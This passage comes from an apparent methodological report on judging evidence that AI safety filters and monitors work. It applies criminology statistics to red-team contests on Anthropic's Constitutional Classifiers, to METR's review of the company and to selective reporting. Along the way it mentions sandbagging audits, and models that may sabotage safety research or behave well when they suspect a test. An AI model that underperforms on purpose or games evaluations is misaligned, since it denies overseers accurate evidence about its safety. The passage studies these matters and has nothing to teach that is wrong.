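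Even a detection rate can be hard to estimate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a team looked for models that deliberately underperformed. The researchers could not estimate a detection rate because there was only one team, and after the first search it knew too much to repeat the exercise.

In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the AI Security Institute found no instances of four models sabotaging safety research. It cautions that it tried a limited set of scenarios and that the models' awareness of being tested complicates the results. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a rater would need to know how often the same scenarios expose a model that does sabotage research. If such a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, even a detection rate measured with a positive control could be too high.

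The rater must also count campaigns, rather than attempts, as trials. An expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, has run one campaign, which is one trial. Counting it as 100 trials would make a clean result look like much stronger evidence than it is.

### When prompts are near-copies

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but test suites often contain many versions of the same request. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a rival suite, counted only 58 unique behaviours among AdvBench's 520 prompts. If the other prompts added no information, the limit after a clean result would be about 5%, not 0.57%. That is the worst case, because a model may refuse one wording and accept another.

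Statisticians usually correct for such overlap by dividing the number of prompts by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. This gives a rough effective sample size. With about nine prompts in a group and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 104, and the limit is nearly 3%.

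The correction for related questions varies in size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that it roughly tripled the margin of error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. The biology and chemistry suite in *FUSE* (2026) has 200 queries, of which about 162 are effectively unique. Treating all 200 as independent would understate the margin of error by a factor of only 1.11. A rater should therefore ask for the number of groups as well as the number of prompts.

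Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent trials either. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive individual responses, so the missing figure would be more useful.

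### Rare answers to ordinary requests

Testing each prompt once can also miss harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B produced harm on 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and on 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. These figures are not fully comparable, because the model always picked the most likely next word for the single answers, while the repeated answers included random variation. Even so, they show that a refusal on one attempt gives little assurance against someone who can repeat the request thousands of times.

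Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such rare answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it misbehaves more often, collect harmful answers from the altered version, and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it, to correct for the alteration. The method can estimate a harm rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Kaur's sample sizes apply to ordinary independent trials, so evaluators with access to the model's internals can use this method to avoid needing that many. But an innocent rewording of a request can change the harm rate by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

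*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to predict how a model will behave over the number of requests it will receive in use. The paper expresses hope that past requests will often be representative of future ones. That is more plausible for requests that cause harm by accident than for requests from attackers who change their methods after each refusal.

### What the scorer counts and what users ask

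A likelihood ratio also depends on evaluators using the same scoring rule throughout. If an automated judge misses half of all harmful answers, 520 clean scores put the true harm rate below about 1.2% rather than 0.57%. A clean result from a stricter judge is more informative because that judge counts more answers as harmful. Switching to a more lenient judge after seeing the results can turn a failed test into a clean one without any change to the model.

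The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur found that, by one measure, prompts within two popular suites were about three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user requests. But those requests came mostly from ordinary users, and an attack suite ought to differ from them, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the suites resemble real attacks. The number of prompts doesn't show this either, and a clean result on a million unrealistic prompts puts no limit on the harm rate in use.

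### Larger trials often show smaller effects

Criminologists have found that making a trial larger doesn't always make it more informative. Weisburd, Petrosino and Mason, in *When Bigger is Not Better*, reviewed 76 randomised experiments on criminal sanctions such as probation and arrest. The larger experiments should have been much better at detecting a given effect, but the experiments with the largest effects were on average only a quarter to a fifth the size of those with the smallest effects. This cancelled out most of the advantage. Criminologists call this the Weisburd paradox.

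Weisburd and colleagues suggested that large programmes are harder to deliver consistently. In a New York experiment that diverted defendants from prosecution, about 40% of the 410 people assigned to the programme never received it. In a Memphis scheme for young offenders, 785 participants received between 11% and 140% of the planned treatment. Large trials also tend to recruit a wider mix of people, and a sanction that helps some of them may do nothing for others.

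The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the examples suggest. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote to the report that they found no clear link between an experiment's size and reported failures of treatment. In *Sample size, effect size, and statistical power*, Nelson, Wooditch and Dario (2015) examined 402 outcomes from 66 experiments and again found that effects shrank as samples grew. Disclosed problems with delivery did not explain the pattern.

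*Type M error might explain Weisburd's Paradox* (Gelman, Skardhamar and Aaltonen, 2017) offers a simpler explanation. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large. If researchers are more likely to publish significant results, small published studies will exaggerate effects even if every programme is delivered perfectly. In one example, the true effect is at most 2 percentage points and the standard error is 8.1. Any significant estimate would be at least eight times the size of the true effect, with about a one in four chance of being in the wrong direction. Many of the published results were not significant, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but 42 of the 63 papers that Gelman and colleagues checked had at least one significant result.

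Both explanations are probably partly right, and under either one, a large benefit in a small trial poorly predicts the benefit at full scale. *Design Sensitivity in Criminal Justice Experiments* (1993), the published version of the original review, concludes that the easier management of small trials doesn't make up for their size.

Software is less prone to uneven delivery in large studies, because a filter handles the hundred-thousandth request the same way as the first. Delivery can still become uneven when a company extends the filter to new products and languages or hires more people to review alerts, so raters should check that the mitigation was running throughout a large study. An evaluator who enlarges a test with near-copies of old prompts will also learn less from each added prompt.

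### What to write when a study is too small

Before looking at the results, the rater writes down which harm rates to compare and what likelihood ratio would be convincing. Ten seems a reasonable default, with a higher ratio for catastrophic harms. If even a clean result could not reach the chosen ratio, the study is too small to support the claim. The rater then writes "unknown: too small" rather than "does not work", because a small clean study is no evidence that the mitigation fails.

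An entry for a clean AdvBench test might read:

The test used 520 prompts in about 58 groups, with one answer per prompt, and found no harmful answers. At 95% confidence, the harm rate is below 0.57% if the prompts are independent, or below about 5% if the prompts within each group are near-copies. The claim is that the filter cuts the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. Even if the prompts are independent, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%, so this likelihood ratio barely favours the claim. For a clean result to be ten times as likely at the lower rate, the test would need about 4,600 independent prompts. The verdict on this evidence is "unknown" because the test is too small.

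The entry records what the study did establish, which may be enough for a more modest claim about a common harm. It also gives the developer a target for the next test. Often a rater won't have the figures to complete the entry. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials. When the figures are missing, the verdict is "unknown: not reported", which the developer can often fix without running another test.

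For some harms, no practical number of prompts will be enough. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of failure for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. The rater should record this limit and look for a different kind of evidence, such as a red-team campaign with a known detection rate, instead of asking for a slightly larger test.

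## Combining studies when results are missing and evaluators have a stake

After grading each study, a rater has to combine the grades into one verdict. The available studies may be a biased selection, because someone chose which results to publish and often wanted the mitigation to succeed, so a rater can judge each study correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

### How missing results mislead

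Publication bias arises when researchers, journals or sponsors publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. This can happen without anyone lying. An editor may find "street lights made no clear difference" a dull conclusion, and a researcher who expects a rejection may never write up such a result. Sherman and colleagues acknowledged a "widely reported bias" against publishing statistically insignificant results, and a "fugitive" literature of unpublished evaluations that they could not search in the six months they had.

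Suppose 100 councils each test a brand of street light that has no effect on burglary. At the usual significance threshold, two or three of them will find a significant fall in burglary by luck. If only those councils publish, a rater will find two or three studies, all favourable. If the studies use level 3 designs, they are enough for the verdict "works" under the Maryland rule. The rule also requires most of the remaining evidence to agree, but this is no protection when the other councils' results are unpublished.

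Publication bias also exaggerates the benefits of measures that do work, as Gelman and colleagues argued about small trials. The exaggeration grows as statistical power falls. Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 0.80. Suppose a better brand of light prevents 20 burglaries a year on a typical estate. The table shows what happens if councils publish only significant benefits.

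| Power of each study | Studies published, out of 100 | Smallest estimate that is significant | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 | 14 burglaries | 23 burglaries |
| 0.60 | 60 | 18 burglaries | 26 burglaries |
| 0.20 | 20 | 35 burglaries | 45 burglaries |

At a power of 0.20, no published study can be close to the true effect of 20, because an estimate that small would not be significant. Pooling the published studies makes this worse in one respect, because the average looks precise even though the estimates behind it are inflated.

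Mean power is about 0.60 across 81 meta-analyses in criminology, each of which pools the results of many studies. Studies with that power miss four real effects in ten and, judging by the table, would exaggerate the rest by nearly 30% if nobody published the misses. True mean power may be lower, because estimates of this kind usually treat the pooled effect in each meta-analysis as the real one, and publication bias inflates pooled effects. The mean can also hide a wide spread. If half the studies had a power of 0.95 and half had 0.25, the mean would still be 0.60, but the low-powered half would account for most of the missed effects and most of the exaggeration.

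Researchers can also distort a result without hiding a whole study. They may measure several outcomes and report only the best one, or drop participants who spoil the pattern. They may check the results after each batch of data and stop collecting once the results are significant. Checking five times at equal intervals raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Criminologists call these questionable research practices. Stopping at the first significant result is especially tempting in AI testing, where a new batch may take only minutes.

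Trials with disappointing results do get published in criminology. Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation* summarises an argument by Megan Stevenson, an American legal scholar, that the most rigorous studies often find no effect, that the effects they do find rarely last, and that successes seldom replicate. Stevenson, who draws on a subset of randomised trials, attributes this to the programmes, which change one isolated thing in a complicated social world. The published null results suggest that publication bias in the field is far from total. Large, publicly funded trials are hard to hide, so the bias is probably worst among small, cheap studies, and many tests of AI mitigations are small and cheap.

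### Looking for the missing studies

A funnel plot is one of the three main ways reviewers look for missing results. It shows each study as a dot, with the estimated effect on the horizontal axis and the study's precision on the vertical axis. Precise studies should cluster near the true effect at the top, and imprecise ones should scatter to both sides at the bottom, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one bottom corner of the funnel will be empty.

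Reviewers commonly ask for at least ten studies before using a funnel plot, and few AI mitigations have that many. The plot also needs studies of different sizes, so it is little help if every developer runs the same 520 prompts. And a corner of the plot may be empty even when no results are missing. If small programmes are easier to run well, as Weisburd and colleagues suggested when they found weaker effects in larger trials, small studies will show larger effects anyway.

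A study registry reveals missing results more directly. Researchers enter each study in a public list before they know its result, so a rater who finds 20 entries and 3 published reports knows that 17 results are missing, though not what they were. (CrimeSolutions is a registry of programmes rather than studies.) Sherman and colleagues called for a central registry of crime-prevention evaluations, published or not, partly because learning what doesn't work is as valuable as learning what does.

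Registries fail if registration is voluntary, if nobody compares the entry with the final report, or if the entry is so vague that any outcome would fit it. AI testing adds another weakness, because a developer can test a filter in an afternoon and register the same test the next morning, already knowing roughly how it will come out. A policing trial is hard to run in secret and register afterwards because it may take years and involve hundreds of people.

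Reviewers can also search for unpublished reports by writing to researchers and agencies or looking through dissertations. The Maryland team found some unpublished evaluations this way with help from the National Institute of Justice. But these searches can find only results that somebody wrote down and is willing to share. A government may hold back an evaluation that embarrasses it, and a company may record a failed test only as a line in an engineer's log.

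These methods can indicate that results are missing but seldom recover them. The form therefore has space next to the list of studies for the rater to record how many studies of the claim were started, as far as anyone can tell, and how many have reported results. If nobody outside the company knows how many were started, the rater should note that.

### Developers as evaluators

Even if every result were public, it would matter who produced it. Across 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from offending, evaluators who had great influence over the treatment reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators. Since all the trials were randomised, weak study designs alone don't explain the difference.

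Earlier reviews support this. Of 50 previous meta-analyses, 12 had tested whether the evaluator's involvement mattered, and 11 of those found larger effects when evaluators were influential or involved. If involvement made no difference, the chance of at least 11 of 12 leaning that way would be about 1 in 300. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because meta-analyses often include the same trials. Reviewers may also have run the test in some of the other 38, found no difference and not reported it, which would itself be publication bias.

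Criminologists have two main explanations for the pattern. The "cynical" view is that people with a stake in a programme bias its evaluation, knowingly or not, through the practices described above. The "high fidelity" view is that developers deliver the programme better, because they train the staff themselves and notice when mentors stop turning up. If the second view is right, the larger effects are real, but a city that buys the programme without the developer's attention shouldn't expect them.

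Kumpfer, Scheier and Brown (2018) describe a series of failed replications in terms close to the second explanation. Family programmes succeeded in tightly controlled trials but not when independent agencies and research teams delivered them under looser conditions. Karol Kumpfer has a stake in the answer because she developed one of the best-known programmes of this kind, the Strengthening Families Program, though she could still be right.

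A randomised trial of family skills training with 715 families in Washington, D.C., shows how hard the dispute is to settle. It found no significant benefits, but the organisers had great difficulty recruiting and keeping families, and delivery was uneven. A supporter can blame the result on the delivery, while a sceptic can reply that the programme doesn't work in Washington if it can't keep families there.

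When outsiders both deliver and evaluate a programme and find a smaller effect than its developers did, we can't tell whether the change in delivery or the change in evaluation mattered. Suppose a programme cuts reoffending by 30% when its developers do both jobs and by 5% when outsiders do both. To separate the two explanations, the developers could deliver the programme while outsiders measure the results. A figure near 30% would support the high fidelity view, that developers deliver the programme better, and one near 5% would support the cynical view, that developers' evaluations are biased.

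Records can help where nobody will pay for that experiment. If developers' trials still report larger effects than independent trials with equally good delivery, delivery can't explain the difference. Comparing published outcomes with those in the original plan would show whether developers switch outcomes more often than other researchers do. Preregistration can also help distinguish the two views. If developers are choosing the best of several results, their advantage should shrink once they have to name the main outcome in advance. The existing evidence doesn't establish a substantial bias, but it doesn't rule one out either.

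### What changes with software

The high fidelity view is much less persuasive for a filter. An outsider can run the same version at the same settings on the same model, so if the outsider finds a much smaller effect, the staff are unlikely to be the reason. Delivery matters more for monitoring, where a company that trains its human reviewers well may get much better results than one that uses the same software but ignores the alerts.

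In AI safety, outsiders may also get worse results than developers because they attack the defences harder. The developers whose defences failed in *The Attacker Moves Second* may have honestly reported results from weaker attacks. To check a developer's evaluation for bias, a rater should compare it with an independent study that used equally strong attacks.

The form's fourth rating, independence, has three grades. The lowest is for evaluators who developed the mitigation, the middle for evaluators the developer chose or paid, and the highest for evaluators independent of the developer. A low grade does not mean that anyone cheated, and a developer's careful study may be better than an outsider's careless one.

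Evaluators can also have a stake in a defence that competes with the one they are testing. Some of the *AutoDojo* researchers had created ROPE, one of the defences they tested. They were independent of the filters that did badly, but a rater should still record their connection to ROPE.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Developers run most of the tests of their own mitigations and choose what to publish. They have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

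METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much this arrangement can reveal. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI helps with the research. Although the assessment did not test a mitigation, it is one of the most thorough outside reviews of an AI company so far, and METR described the terms of the review in unusual detail.

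According to Bot Mutiny's online summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

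Part of the evidence is public. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also published results from other analyses of the data, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 from a calculation that included models from all developers. Publishing these alternatives is good research practice, because a less scrupulous evaluator could have confidently reported only 1.1 or 2.9.

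Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and if it is the only one, these redactions differ from publication bias, because Anthropic would have withheld the same material whether or not it favored the company. Readers can't check whether it is the only reason. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but the public can't examine much of the evidence behind them.

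Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the cancellation did not suppress a finding. But the company could have known the answer, so a rater should not treat the missing check like a study that nobody happened to do.

On the form, METR's independence would get the middle grade, because Anthropic chose it and controlled its access. Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR's position is more awkward than those criteria suggest. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's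 work.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One weakness was a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and framing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The middle grade seems right for an evaluator that publicly criticises the company it reviews but depends on it for future access.

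### Selective reporting in AI safety

The evidence of selective reporting in AI safety consists mostly of individual cases, one of which became known through METR's access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

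The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but still gave readers the wrong impression, because most of them would not guess that "not yet 2" could mean 1.97, or that the company thought it might already have passed 2. Outsiders know about the difference only because METR read both versions. For most claims about filters or monitors, no outsider reads the private version.

Kaur found that companies more often report a harm rate without the exact counts behind it. The omission may not be deliberate, but it lets a company describe a result favourably without giving readers the data they would need to dispute it.

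A developer's control over publication can also weaken the evidence from an honest favourable review. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A single favourable review then cuts the odds that a system is unsafe to a quarter of what they were. If the company quietly commissions three such reviews and publishes only a favourable one, an unsafe system would get at least one approval 49% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time, so the published review only halves the odds. Readers can't detect the problem unless they know how many reviews were started.

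This makes a veto over publication more serious than it may look. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed those terms and reported that Anthropic had made no redactions and that they themselves had not changed any conclusions. That is reassuring about their review, but it gives readers no information about any review that a company did veto.

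The reviewers also described their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied only on the company's internal risk report. The November assessment had far deeper access, but most of its best evidence was redacted. The number of redactions is a poor measure of disclosure, because an evaluator with more access sees more secrets, and a review with many redactions may still be more informative than one with none.

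It is better to ask whether the conclusions depend on what is missing. Lucas Sato of METR did this for its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and said that the redactions had affected neither the conclusions nor the tone. By November 2026, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This disclosure is perhaps the most useful reporting standard to come out of these reviews, and other evaluators could include it in a single sentence. It still leaves gaps, however. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence, it did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

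In 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. But partnering with an evaluator does not commit a company to publishing the results, whatever they are. Vaid's experiments on cheating agents show that preregistration is possible in AI safety, but Vaid did it voluntarily.

A developer could disclose most of what readers need to know about a test of a mitigation without helping attackers. It can withhold the wording of a successful jailbreak and still publish how many tests it began, how many attempts each included, how many succeeded and on which versions. It can also say when it chose the main outcome and why it stopped testing. The form has fields for these details and for whether the conclusion depends on anything withheld. If the developer won't supply them, the verdict is "unknown: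 not reported" unless other studies are good enough to support a verdict on their own.

### The verdict rule

After rating the studies and recording the gaps, the rater can give a verdict on the claim. The rule for the verdict adapts the Maryland rule by adding test pressure, independence and the version of the system.

| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Works | At least two studies at design level 3 or above, under adaptive or field pressure, that support the claim; at least one is independent; most other evidence agrees; no later contrary result on the current version |
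| Promising | One study at design level 3 or above, under adaptive or field pressure, that supports the claim, whoever did it; most other evidence agrees |
| Does not work | The same standard as for "works", with the studies contradicting the claim |
| Unknown | Anything else, with the reason written down |

Requiring a study from an outside team protects against selective publication. If a filter does nothing and its developer privately runs 20 independent tests of it, there is about a 9% chance that at least two will show a significant benefit by luck, which would satisfy a rule that required only two positive studies. If one of the two has to come from an outside team, and only one outside team tests the filter and publishes whatever it finds, the chance of wrongly concluding that the filter works falls to about 1%.

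This protection disappears if the outsiders hide their failures too. If ten outside teams test the same useless filter and publish only significant benefits, the chance of wrongly concluding that it works is back to about 10%. Academics have no stake in the filter, but they benefit from publishing interesting results. A preregistered independent study is therefore stronger evidence than one that wasn't preregistered.

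Some effective mitigations will also miss the verdict "works" under the rule. If each study has a power of 0.60, two studies of an effective mitigation will both find a significant benefit only 36% of the time. With three studies, the chance that at least two find one is 65%. This problem should be smaller in AI because software evaluators can often increase power by running more trials, which criminologists can't do with housing estates. Many sound mitigations will still be rated "promising" for a while, and a company may reasonably use one in the meantime.

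A rating of "does not work" requires evidence that rules out the minimum effect stated in the claim, not just the absence of a significant benefit. Suppose a company claims that its filter at least halves the number of harmful answers. A study that estimates a 10% reduction, with a plausible range from −5% to 25%, contradicts the claim. If a study estimates a 30% reduction, with a range from −10% to 60%, the filter could still halve harmful answers, so a rater who had only studies like that would write "unknown: too small".

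Combining independence with a level 3 design may be the hardest requirement to meet. Anyone can compare a downloadable model with and without a filter, but only the developer can switch off the filter on its own servers. Outsiders without access to the unfiltered system can attack the protected one for months and still produce only level 1 evidence, and outsiders whom the developer selects for access get only the middle grade for independence. A developer can therefore keep its mitigation at "promising" or "unknown" by refusing access. It seems fair to hold the developer to that lower grade, since it could let evaluators it did not select run the comparison.

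### Why a verdict expires

Sherman and colleagues at Maryland described all their conclusions as provisional, reflecting what researchers knew in late 1996. They expected new research to change their lists and planned regular updates. Verdicts on AI mitigations go out of date faster, because the systems and the attackers change as well as the research.

METR's review of Anthropic's August report appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, the date of the models it covered. METR spent eleven weeks on its own assessment, which is most of the 90 days covered by the invented company's claim about its filter. If every version needed two new studies of that length, hardly any mitigation would ever receive a verdict.

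The rule therefore accepts studies of earlier versions, as long as no result from the current version contradicts them. Each verdict still expires at the end of the period stated in the claim, or sooner if the developer replaces the model or substantially changes the mitigation, so that old successes don't count indefinitely. An evaluator can renew a verdict by repeating the most demanding of the earlier tests on the current version, which should take much less time than designing a new test. The attackers in the repeated test must be free to try new methods, because the developer may have fixed only the weaknesses that the first test found.

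A new jailbreak doesn't automatically cancel a verdict. If the claim is that a filter halves the number of novices who get weapons advice, one expert's success doesn't contradict it. A method that any novice can copy from a forum might contradict it, so the rater should suspend the verdict until someone has measured how much protection is left. When a verdict expires without a new test, it becomes "unknown: expired" rather than "does not work", because the filter may still be as effective as before. But a customer can't assume that last year's "works" applies to this year's product, which hasn't been tested.

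## Grading the evidence for filters

The best-documented AI filter is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published two papers on it with unusually detailed results, so a rater can fill in most of the form.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English for what belongs in each category. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing the system, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

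*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns the rules into a filter. A language model writes large numbers of requests and answers that fit each rule. Further steps translate and reword these examples, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on the examples and on a stock of harmless text. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add a rule and generate more examples.

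The 2025 design used one classifier to read each request before it reached Claude and another to score the answer as Claude wrote it. The second classifier cut the answer off if the score passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. A filter that blocked every answer would stop every attack, so a rater needs to know the refusal rate before crediting a filter for the attacks it stopped.

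### The prototype and the usable version

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways, and readers can easily confuse the results. Human red-teamers attacked a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with prizes of up to $15,000, and 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

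The contestants were looking for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. This is a sensible outcome to measure because a novice would need help with many steps. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, all ten would succeed only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak, or full break, would work at every step.

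None of the 113 reports contestants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, even when an answer counted with only half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so the company could hardly have sold it.

The contest alone rates level 1, because nobody attacked an unfiltered copy for comparison. Sharma and colleagues partly filled this gap by running a random tenth of the contestants' prompts through versions with and without the classifiers. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time without the classifiers and 0.5% of the time with both. This comparison rates level 3, and the pressure counts as adaptive because people wrote the prompts while trying to beat this filter. The comparison may understate the benefit, because contestants who faced no filter would have asked more directly and probably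 succeeded more than 14% of the time.

The outcome is still a proxy. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers had exploited the grading method and were less useful than their scores suggested. The choice of questions also mattered greatly, since only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

Anthropic then built a usable version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. Sharma and colleagues tested this version only on computer-generated attacks prepared in advance. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the filter, a reduction of about 95%. This test rates level 3, with fixed attacks. It may also slightly overstate how well the filter works, because Sharma and colleagues chose the filter's thresholds partly by how well it caught attacks in their own collection.

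In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past the usable version on eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic. The filter held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a full break. The demonstration rates level 1, adaptive.

These results don't prove that the usable version was weaker than the prototype. If full breaks were equally hard to find in both, the only one found would have turned up in the demonstration about 44% of the time. But the filter that went thousands of hours without a full break was one nobody could use, and the usable version was fully broken in less than a week. No version has had both the prototype's record and the usable version's refusal rate, so a company that quotes the two together is misleading its readers.

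No study of the usable version both compares it with an unfiltered model and tests it against adaptive attackers. The claim that this version at least halves successful attacks is therefore "unknown" under the verdict rule, although the automated test makes a large benefit likely.

### The 2026 successor

In January 2026, Anthropic published a redesigned system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the older classifiers evaluated requests and answers separately, which red-teamers had found ways to exploit. The new system replaces the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request.

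This took more compute, so they added a check in front of it that takes less. In the final version, that check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to Claude's internal calculations as it writes. The probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier.

The table shows results from Anthropic's paid red-teaming of the four designs. A failure counts as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

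| Design | Model protected | Serious failures | Queries | Traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts "by more than half". The rate did fall that much, from 1.87 to 0.88 serious failures per 100,000 queries, but luck could easily produce a gap this large. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries and had two of the 15 serious failures. If the two designs were equally good, it would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. The difference would have met the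 usual threshold for statistical significance only if the exchange classifier had had no serious failures.

The exchange classifier's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one-twentieth to about twice the older design's rate. Even this range is too narrow, because it is valid only if the queries are independent, and a skilled attacker who finds one failure may well find another.

The final version's single failure is no more conclusive. If that version were no better than the older design, it would have had one failure or none about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer designs had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, a difference at least this large in their favor would occur by luck about 4.5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the newer designs are better, but the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

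The designs also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that the system's resistance to attack depends largely on the classifiers. That is plausible, but they could have settled the question by testing both filters on the same model. They also changed the prizes and questions before testing the two-stage design. The comparison therefore rates level 2, adaptive, and the claim that the successor halves serious failures is "unknown: too small".

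### Seventeen hundred hours without a full break

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a full break. If each hour were an independent trial, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about one full break per 580 hours of attack. Ten people working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half.

This result is also hard to distinguish from luck. Attackers found four full breaks, all in the older design. If the final version were just as easy to break, there would still be about a 37% chance that all four breaks came from queries to the older design.

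The two-stage design gives a stronger reason for caution. Paid red-teamers made 569,000 queries without finding a full break in it either, but experts outside the contest found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The contest missed these breaks despite involving nearly three times as many queries as the final version's contest. The final version may be better, but the absence of full breaks in its contest can't establish that.

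Government tests have produced less favourable results than the contests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government teams found ways to fully break its defences, and that Anthropic used these findings to improve them. On 17 February 2026, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

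The filters may still make breaking in much harder. Computer Weekly, a technology news site, reports that the time the institute's red-teamers needed for a full break rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, although every system they tested was vulnerable. The trend is only level 2 evidence about filters, because the models changed too.

Anthropic could get a much better rating with little extra work by assigning a random half of the red-teamers in its next contest to a copy of the model without the filter. The unfiltered copy would only need to answer questions whose answers would be safe to release, like those used in the 2025 contest. This would be a level 5 study under adaptive pressure.

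### What the filters cost

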